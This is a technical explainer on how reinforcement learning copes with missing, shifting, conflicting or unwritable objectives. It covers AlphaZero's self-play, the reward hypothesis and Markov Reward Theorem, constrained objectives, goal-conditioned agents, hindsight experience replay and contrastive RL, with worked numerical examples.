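# Reinforcement learning when the objective varies, changes, is incomplete or must be learned

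## What a win condition does in training, and what its absence could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its best-known successes are game-playing programs. Chess, Go and most other games have a win condition, a rule fixed before play that lets anyone tell from the final position who has won. Wars, elections and negotiations mostly lack such a rule. The parties want different things and revise their aims along the way, and people can still dispute the outcome decades later. Whether a program could learn strategic skill in such contests from reward depends on what the win condition does during training and whether something else can serve the same purpose.

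### States, actions and rewards

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, often with later rewards counted for less:

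G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward at the end of the episode counts as much as a reward now.

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, defines it by five items: the states, the actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, the reward for each such transition, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. In a board game the position is the state, a move is an action, and γ is 1. (Chess departs from the model slightly, because its rules on repetition require a memory of earlier positions.)

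A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it follows a certain policy from there on. It matters in board games because rewards are sparse. In chess the reward is zero after every move except the last, so the agent needs a learned value function to judge whether the twelfth move was a good one.

### How a final score reaches earlier moves

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the learner plays X and gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. It keeps a table with one number for every position it can leave to its opponent, as an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Finished games have their actual score, 1 or 0, and every other entry starts at 0.5. Each time the learner moves, or the game ends, it shifts the entry for its previous position, s, part of the way towards the entry for the new one, s′:

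V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α, here 0.5, sets the size of the shift. This update is the simplest case of temporal-difference learning. The general rule, which Plaat also gives, adds any reward received along the way and applies the discount factor.

In position A, X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre. O takes a third corner, which threatens to complete a diagonal. X blocks by taking the last corner, which happens to leave X with two lines that each need one more mark. This is position B. O can block only one of them, so X completes the other and scores 1.

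After this first game the entry for B rises from 0.5 to 0.75, halfway to the final score. The entry for A does not change, because B still stood at 0.5 when X reached it. If the same game occurs again, A moves to 0.625 and B to 0.875. After a third game A stands at 0.75. The score has travelled back one position at a time. In some other game X fails to block, O completes the diagonal, and the entry for the position X left behind falls to 0.25. From then on the table favours the block, although nobody has told the program anything about blocking or double threats. (The learner must still sometimes try moves that its table rates lower, or it would never discover that an estimate was wrong.)

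The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by asking which moves on a Go board led to winning the match. The table gives an answer for tic-tac-toe, but without a final score, every number in it would be 0.5.

### Self-play

Chess has far too many positions to store a value for each in a table, so modern programs use a neural network to estimate the values of new positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that used this approach to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. AlphaZero learned by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides.

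The training loop runs as follows. The network takes in a position and puts out an estimate v of the final result, together with a probability for each legal move. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore 800 simulated continuations and then picks a move, usually a better one than the network alone would have favoured. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to the final position and obtains z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. It attaches that outcome to the positions of the game and adjusts the network to reduce

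(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards the search's preferences, π, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games. A single game gives AlphaZero a target for every position in it, so the score does not have to spread backwards gradually as it does in the tic-tac-toe table.

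According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Arthur Samuel of IBM used a form of self-play for checkers in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached expert level with it in the 1990s. In self-play, a program faces an opponent as strong as itself, so the examples progress from easy to hard without anyone arranging them. Plaat credits this ordering for much of the method's speed.

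### What the win condition supplied

AlphaZero's designers got several things from the rules of chess, and these are easy to overlook because they always occur together in a game.

One benefit of the win condition was that it gave AlphaZero a training target nobody had to interpret. Older chess programs such as Stockfish evaluated positions by features that experts had chosen, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature is a guess about what tends to lead to victory. AlphaZero needed no such guesses because z is the game's actual result, and any two people who apply the rules to the same final position will get the same z.

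The program could also grade its games by the rules, without a human judge. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in twelve and 21 million of Go in thirty-four. A person who spent one minute judging each chess game would need more than eighty years without a break. The program applied the same rules during its search to score any simulated continuation that reached the end of a game. Generating the training games took 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, but judging them took almost no computing.

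The rules made any two players comparable as well. Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of AlphaZero on the Elo scale, which assigns each player a number e and estimates the chance that player a defeats player b as

1 / (1 + exp(c[e(b) − e(a)]))

where c is a constant. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so players who have never met can still have a place on one scale. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, relied on such comparisons inside training: a new network had to beat the reigning one by a margin of 55% before it could take over the generation of games.

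Finally, winning meant the same thing in training and in testing, so progress on the training score was also progress on what the testers measured. When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, the players had a minute for each move instead of the 40 milliseconds used in training, but the definition of a win had not changed.

The rules of chess provide a perfect simulator as well as a win condition, and the two are easy to confuse. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that all these results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A football manager knows exactly what winning a match means but cannot simulate one accurately. So when a method that excels at games fails elsewhere, the lack of a win condition is only one possible cause. Hidden information is another, though it has proved less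 of an obstacle than it once seemed, at least in games with a clear rule for who wins. The program Libratus beat four professional poker players in 2017, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019 at StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map.

Google DeepMind has itself pointed out this common factor. In August, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) wrote in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the company's earlier work had shown that AI could "master any game given a clear objective and enough training". They added that the real world has no scores or rule books. The company's programme now includes EVE Online, a game that has run continuously for more than twenty years and whose players shape its politics and economy.

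### Four ways a win condition can be missing

Engineers who apply reinforcement learning outside games meet this problem in more than one form. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists multi-objective or poorly specified reward functions among nine obstacles. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) treats unspecified rewards, multiple objectives and non-stationarity as separate challenges. There, non-stationarity refers to changes in the environment's behaviour, not in the goal. For strategic contests, it helps to distinguish four cases, because they do not all remove the same part of what a win condition provides.

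The goal may differ from task to task, but someone still states it each time. An officer might be ordered to hold a bridge on Monday and clear a road on Tuesday. Each order has its own test of success, so a computer can still grade the result in a simulation. But there is no longer a single target, so a policy that has learned to hold bridges may be useless for clearing roads, and the player who is better at one task may be worse at the other.

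A task may have several goals that conflict. In KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch*, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning, asked what a doctor is trying to achieve, given that doctors trade limbs against length of life, and patients' health against revenue. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the more general point that most systems have several quantities to minimise, and recommends tracking each objective separately. A policy's result is then a list of numbers. If one policy scores (5, 3) and another (3, 5), there is no winner, even if both scores are accurate, until somebody decides what one objective is worth in terms of the other. The objectives can also belong to different people. Leike and colleagues deliberately set that problem aside and consider a single agent that serves a single user.

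A goal can also change over time. A government might go to war to defend a border and a year later want to overthrow its neighbour's regime. The aim may be entirely clear at each moment, and a program could grade against it. But an agent trained before the change has learned a value function that estimates future reward under the old aim, so a position valued at 0.9 may be worth very little under the new one.

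The hardest case to fix by programming is a goal that nobody can write down. Leike and colleagues argue that for work such as running a business, the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the work done. An engineer can always write some formula, but it may measure something other than what that person wants. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people, which is measurable, but Tay engaged them with racist insults until the company withdrew it less than a day later. Without a formula that captures the goal, training loses its unambiguous target and the grading that took no human effort, since the judgements must come from people or from a model trained to predict them.

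Wars and political campaigns usually combine several of these cases. The members of an alliance, for example, can have conflicting aims that shift during the fighting and that no one has stated precisely.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who say that reinforcement learning needs a win condition can mean two different things. The weak claim is that particular techniques fail without one. AlphaZero's training loop is an obvious candidate, since the first term of its loss requires z, the game's result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expressed this kind of doubt when he told Quanta Magazine that he was not sure the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily.

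The strong claim is that no learner driven by reward can acquire strategic skill without a fixed win condition. Lipton came close to saying this in KDnuggets, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, when he wrote that "our entire paradigm for learning requires well-formed objectives" settled in advance. But he was describing the methods of the day, and he asked only for a single quantity whose maximisation amounts to success, which is looser than a rule for who has won.

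The best evidence for the weak claim would be a controlled comparison that keeps the game and the simulator, removes or blurs the final score, and tests whether a technique that used to work now fails while another reward-driven technique works. The strong claim covers every possible method, so a single clear success would refute it. Supporting it would require either repeated failures across very different techniques, in settings with good simulators, ample data and some usable form of evaluation, or a general argument for why all such techniques must fail.

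Every reinforcement learner has a reward, so if any reward counted as a fixed win condition, the strong claim would be true by definition. (Whether a reward can express every goal, as the reward hypothesis holds, is a separate question.) The claim is worth testing only if reward may also come from other sources, such as an instruction that changes with each task or a person's opinion of the result. Where no rule determines the winner, researchers have to measure skill some other way, for instance by reporting each objective separately, setting goals the agent has not met before, or asking judges who took no part in the training. Lipton suspected that machine learning had advanced partly because its measures of success, such as chess ratings, were so uncontroversial. If so, weak evidence of strategic skill in a contest where success is disputed may reflect poor measurement as much as poor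 learning.

Lacking a fixed objective is different from lacking any evaluation. If finished games of tic-tac-toe receive no score, every entry in the table starts at 0.5 and every difference in the update rule is zero, so the table stays at 0.5 however long the program plays. Both sides can accept that a reward-driven learner learns nothing without evaluation.

People often evaluate things without a fixed objective. Voters who could not define good government can still say which of two governments they preferred. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If they are right, people can train agents to do things that people could not do themselves. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it, although asking for an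 explanation as well usually makes evaluation easier again. Strategic outcomes may be hard to evaluate for other reasons. The effects of a treaty can take twenty years to appear, and the people judging it may still disagree about them, so a learner that depended on their judgments would receive late, infrequent and noisy rewards.

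## Which goals a reward signal can express

A learner without a win condition still needs a numerical reward at every step, but such rewards may not be able to represent every aim a person might have. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, illustrates the difference with an athlete who endures painful training to reach a later goal.

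The hypothesis is too loosely worded to prove or refute as it stands. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave each phrase a mathematical definition and then worked out exactly which goals satisfy it. (Whether maximising reward is also enough to produce intelligence is a different dispute.)

### Goals as preferences over histories

A history is the record of what an agent has observed and done, written o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Each pair of an observation and an action is a transition, t. Because outcomes are partly random, a plan usually leads to a probability distribution over histories. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over these distributions. For two distributions A and B, A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

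Under this definition, a goal consists of judgements such as a government's preference for a ceasefire on the present border over a coin toss between conquest and defeat. It doesn't require a rule for deciding who wins. The person who holds the preferences can also be the agent's designer, who may observe things that the agent does not.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the histories they produce. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its histories are always at least as good from some length onwards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view but only one choice among several.

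The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for rational preferences. Here pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1.
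4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

The rationale for independence is that both lotteries give C if the coin lands one way, so the preference between them should depend only on what they give if it lands the other way. Continuity means that if an outcome ranks between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as that outcome.

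Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank distributions over histories by the average value of some utility function u, which assigns each history a number. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so, as Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 has meaning only as part of a scale that reproduces somebody's preferences.

### Aims that shift with events

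The four axioms are already enough to produce a reward, provided that it may depend on everything that has happened so far. If h·t is the history h followed by the transition t, the reward for t is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If each reward is the change in utility from one history to the next, the rewards in an episode add up to the utility of the finished history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel.

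A reward based on the whole history can express aims that shift with events. Suppose a government wants only to defend its border, unless the neighbour shells its capital, in which case it wants to overthrow the neighbour's regime. Two wars can then both end with the border restored and the regime still in power, but should receive different total rewards if the capital was shelled in only one of them. A history-based reward can differ between them because the shelling is part of the history. But the government must have ranked both kinds of war in advance. If it later changes its mind in a way that its ranking did not anticipate, it has a second preference relation, and the theorem applies to each relation separately.

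Risk aversion works in the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a certain gain of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility equal to the square root of the total gain reproduces this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. But the reward for a first gain of 5 is then 2.24 and the reward for a second is only 0.93, so the agent cannot work out its reward without knowing what it has already gained.

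Rewards based on full histories require memory. With ten possible transitions at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and a learner will hardly ever see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

Adding information to the state is often a simpler solution. The government in the example needs one extra bit, recording whether the neighbour has shelled the capital, and the cautious gambler needs a running total. Objectives that discount the future at different rates create a similar need, as the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) indicates. If one objective loses a tenth of its weight each month and another loses half, then after six months the first retains 53% of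 its weight and the second less than 2%, so a reward that adds them together has to depend on the date.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest transition. They can then build up long-run values one step at a time, as the tic-tac-toe table did. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, determines when such a reward exists. It requires that each transition t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

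[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

When γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires indifference between two coin tosses. One gives either "t and then A" or "B", and the other gives either "t and then B" or "A". Both offer even chances of A and B and an even chance of going through t, so they differ only in which future t delays. When γ(t) is smaller, going through t first shrinks the difference in value between two futures to γ(t) times its former size but can never reverse their order.

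The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which the utility function obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

In words, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. One direction of the proof is short. The empty history is given a utility of 0, A is h, and B is the empty history. Replacing each side of the indifference by its average utility and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so u(t) is the reward. The proof has also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

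With a constant γ, the equation expands into the usual discounted return, and setting γ(t) to 0 ends an episode. Chess is the special case in which every reward before the last move is zero. A fixed rule for who has won is therefore enough to define a reward, but it isn't necessary. A Markov reward requires a consistent ranking of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that earlier events do not reverse.

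### Two goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues started from behaviour instead of outcomes. A designer names a set of acceptable policies, then looks for a Markov reward that gives each of them a higher value than every policy outside the set. They proved that no such reward exists for some sets, and gave two examples of such sets.

The steady-state counterexample has a left state, where the agent starts, and a right state. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. Action 2 keeps the agent on the left forever, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically and earns the same under any reward. According to Bowling and colleagues, this goal violates their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce, but none of their axioms.

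That loss can matter even when it concerns a state the agent never visits, because people sometimes care about what could have happened. An army may want to keep a line of retreat open even if it never retreats. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, give the example of always being able to return to the start, and prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express them.

The entailment counterexample has the logical form "one or the other, but not both". Suppose a general decides first in the north and then in the south whether to attack or hold, and wants to attack on exactly one front, no matter which. A Markov reward assigns a and h to attacking and holding in the north, and a′ and h′ to the same actions in the south. Both a + h′ and h + a′ would have to exceed both a + a′ and h + h′. But

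(a + h′) + (h + a′) = (a + a′) + (h + h′)

and two larger numbers cannot have the same sum as two smaller ones. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom. After an attack in the north it is better to hold in the south, and after holding in the north it is better to attack, so the first step does reverse the order of what follows. The cure is again a richer state. If the state in the south records what the general did in the north, the southern rewards can differ accordingly.

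To test how often such failures occur, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can find the reward or establish that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

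The difficulty almost disappears if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that depends only on the state and does not randomise is optimal under some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But whoever writes that reward must already know the policy that training was supposed to discover. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, since in a complex task the learner will probably never reach the best one and has to choose among flawed ones.

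### Limits on averages

Memory does not help when a goal violates independence. Constrained objectives, which maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold, can do so. Let r₁ be the ground an army gains and r₂ the margin by which its losses stay below a limit. The commander wants as much r₁ as possible, subject to an average r₂ of at least 0, and has three plans:

| Plan | r₁ | r₂ | Within the limit? |
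|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | no |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Even mix of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even mix of B and C | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

The commander prefers A to B because B breaks the limit, but prefers an equal mix of B and C to an equal mix of A and C because the spare margin in C makes up for the deficit in B. No utility function can reproduce these preferences, because if u(A) is greater than u(B), the average of u(A) and u(C) must be greater than the average of u(B) and u(C).

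A two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows what goes wrong in training. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state it can only stay, and earns 1 on both. Only immediate rewards count, and the constrained reward must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left three times out of four, its best policy there is to stay with probability ⅔ and move with probability ⅓, for an average main reward of 0.5. Always staying averages 0.25, and always moving violates the constraint.

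Adding the two rewards together, with a weight λ on the constrained one, does not reliably produce the right mixture. Moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the learner always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At exactly 1, it has no reason to prefer the right mixture to the forbidden policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained tasks in a wider family of goals that no stationary reward can express.

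A reward-driven learner can still solve such a task, even though no fixed reward expresses it, if the weight changes during training. In the method Szepesvári describes, the weight λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls otherwise. The weight has to adapt faster than the policy. When he reversed the speeds in simulation, the policy kept swinging between extremes.

One can also question whether the goal is sensible. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the commander must carry out C or may choose between A and B. Before the toss, the commander plans to choose B. Once C is ruled out, B on its own exceeds the limit, so the commander switches to A despite having learned nothing about either plan. Bowling and colleagues argue that the right action now should not depend on what could have happened but didn't, and they find this principle much harder to reject than independence.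 Their argument is persuasive for a single operation. A limit on losses over a whole campaign is different because the other operations do take place, and a state that records the losses so far can represent that limit.

Absolute priorities violate continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no gain justifies even the smallest chance of it, as some people think of nuclear war, so no break-even gamble exists. Without continuity, the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a list of utilities in order of priority, where a later utility matters only if all earlier ones are tied. In a finite task, a large enough penalty on the disaster still gives the same best policy, but it cannot reproduce the full ranking.

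### Goods that nobody can rank

Completeness requires a person to be able to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects that some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable, and so may concrete experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who represents a goal by a reward must put all of these on one scale.

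Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. Suppose one peace settlement ends the killing sooner and another brings more war criminals to trial. If the two were equal in value, changing the first to end the war one day earlier would make it the better option. Someone who finds them incomparable might still decline to rank them after that change.

The best reply is that an agent has to do something, and its reward need only be consistent with the judgements people have made. The earlier paper by Abel and colleagues allows a task to be a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked, and a reward has to match it only on the ranked pairs. Suppose two settlements score (5, 3) and (3, 5) for peace and justice, and people rank both above a third at (2, 2) but do not rank them against each other. A reward that weights peace at 0.6 and justice at 0.4 gives totals of 4.2,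 3.8 and 2, which are consistent with the rankings people made.

This reply supports using reward to get acceptable behaviour, but it does not support Sutton's claim that reward can express all that people mean by goals. The weighted reward ranks the first two settlements in a way that nobody does, and the agent will act on that ranking as firmly as on the others. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to know what they give up by using a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards.

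*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) takes the objection further. It accepts that having many drives does not refute the hypothesis, since the state can include whatever context determines their weights, but argues that evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single ordering can rank. This may be a good reason to doubt that evolution maximises anything, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that a designer can write a reward, because no agent has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper.

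### From an expressible goal to a usable reward

These results settle which coherent goals a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for reconstructing the reward from a person's preferences. It uses the person's rankings of short histories and, for each history, the gamble they would consider equally good. If a month of ceasefire has a utility of 2 and two months have a utility of 3, then the reward is 2 and the discount is 3/2 − 1, or 0.5. The procedure is fast, but it assumes that someone can answer every question consistently. A government that cannot state its war aims is unlikely to know what risk of defeat it would accept for a slightly better border. The theorem also starts from a single preference relation, so it does not help when people disagree.

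An agent may be unable to learn from a reward even when it expresses the goal exactly, because the reward may come late and rarely. Abel and colleagues deliberately left the learning process out of their 2021 analysis. More expressive alternatives have their own drawbacks. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared seventeen ways of specifying an objective, including several rewards at once and formulas in temporal logic, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found none that was both more expressive than all the others and straightforward to optimise with existing techniques.

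## Goals given to the agent as inputs

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to pursue different goals by making the goal part of its input. For example, one agent could learn to carry out the orders an officer might receive, such as holding a bridge or clearing a road. If a programmer trained a separate agent for each order, each agent would have to learn the terrain from scratch.

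### One agent, many tests of success

An ordinary policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s, g) also takes in a description of the goal, g, so the same agent can act differently in the same state. Each goal has its own reward, r(s, a, g), such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected return over a distribution of goals, p(g):

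J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀, g) + γr(s₁, a₁, g) + γ²r(s₂, a₂, g) + …]

The average is over goals drawn from p(g) and the episodes that result when the policy pursues each one. The value function also takes the goal as an input. V(s, g) is the expected return from state s if the agent pursues g, so the same state might have a value of 0.9 for holding the bridge and 0.2 for clearing the road.

The agent no longer has a single win condition, but every goal still comes with a test that a computer can apply. The distribution of goals also stays fixed. If clearing roads makes up 1% of the training goals, an agent that always fails at it lowers its average score by at most 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. Whoever chooses the distribution therefore decides how much each kind of failure counts.

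Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these with a single neural network that estimates V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. To train it, they arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then looked for a short vector for each state, φ(s), and each goal, ψ(g), whose dot products reproduce the table. Two networks learned to compute these vectors from descriptions of the state and the goal. This two-stage method took about a tenth as many training steps as direct training.

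The network gives goals with similar descriptions similar lists of numbers, so it can estimate values for a goal it has never trained on. In a maze with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained it only on goals in three of them, and it produced a policy that could also reach goals in the fourth. This was easier because the network had already met the fourth room's squares as states, and it described states and goals in the same way. The experiment also started from correct values, although Schaul and colleagues later learned values from rewards in the same paper. They set aside what they called the "thorny issue of where goals come from".

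### Hindsight experience replay

An agent that rarely reaches its goal gets no useful reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by treating a failure to reach one goal as a success at reaching another.

A corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, shows how it works. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left, step right or stop. It earns 1 for entering the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for anything else. Q(s, a, g) is its estimate of the return from taking action a in cell s while pursuing goal g. All estimates start at 0, and after each step the agent applies

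Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next cell, and drops out if the episode has ended. Here α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

1. The agent aims for cell 9. It knows nothing yet, so it acts at random, steps right four times and stops in cell 4.
2. It stores the four steps in its memory with the goal "cell 9". Every reward is 0, so the update leaves every estimate at 0.
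3. It stores the same four steps a second time with the goal "cell 4" and recalculates the rewards. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 1.
4. When the agent replays this second copy, Q(3, right, 4) rises to 0.5. On the next replay Q(2, right, 4) rises to 0.225, and Q(3, right, 4) to 0.75.

If the agent stored its estimates in a table, none of this would change the estimates for cell 9. But a neural network shares its weights between goals, so learning that "right" leads to cell 4 also raises its estimate of how likely "right" is to lead to cell 5 or 9. An agent that can reliably reach cell 4 will also soon reach cell 5 by chance. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare the effect to a curriculum, because the replayed goals get harder as the agent improves.

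When replaying a step, the agent can also use as the goal any cell it reached later in the same episode. The four steps in the corridor then give ten step-goal pairs. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this version worked best in their tests, with four or eight such goals for each step.

The method assumes that the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. It also needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one goal from actions chosen in pursuit of another. The designer must supply one function that tests whether a state satisfies a goal and another that returns a goal satisfied by a given state.

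The first demonstration used a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a random target row. A standard algorithm could do this with up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible arrangements. With hindsight replay, it could do it with 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵. The team then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck, and to pick up a box and hold it at a chosen point. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay and none without it. On a physical robot, the box-lifting policy succeeded in two out of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observations.

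When rewards were based on the box's distance from the target, the arm failed every task, both with and without hindsight replay. These rewards should have given the agent more guidance, but a plain test of success worked better. The arm also learned faster when the training episodes had many different goals, even if the experimenters cared about only one.

### Goals without a hand-written reward

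Contrastive reinforcement learning does not need a designer to write a reward for each goal, because the agent learns which states tend to follow which actions. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. The score f(s, a, g) is high when the two lists are close together.

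The training data label themselves. For a state and action from some episode, the program takes a state that came later in the same episode as the correct goal, g⁺, and takes wrong goals from other episodes. It then adjusts the networks to reduce

−log[exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)]

where the sum covers the correct goal and the wrong ones. Suppose the agent in the corridor stepped right from cell 2 and later reached cell 4, while cells 0 and 7 come from other episodes. If all three have the same score, the correct one gets a probability of ⅓ and the loss is 1.10. If cell 4 scores 2 and the others 0, its probability is 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. Meanwhile the policy learns to choose actions that give its current goal a high score.

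Designers still decide which goals to set during training and which parts of the state count as the goal, such as a robot's position but not the angle of its elbow. They also need a way to measure success. Wang and colleagues, for example, count how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spends near its goal.

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues compared networks of 4 and 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, and the deeper networks did better on all of them. The average number of steps near the goal rose from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing an object, from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and from 13 to 649 for a humanoid. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked there with 16. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze. Performance in that maze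 continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, although training then took 134 hours instead of 3.

The gains from depth depended on these agents collecting their own experience. A deep network that learned from data gathered by a shallow one did about as badly as another shallow network. The experiments also gave little evidence that depth helps contrastive learning from fixed data.

Learning from fixed data matters for war and politics because nobody can rerun a war to gather more experience. The usual test is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). An agent receives recordings of behaviour in a simulator, with no rewards, and has to learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Its score is how often it succeeds on five pairs of start and goal for each task.

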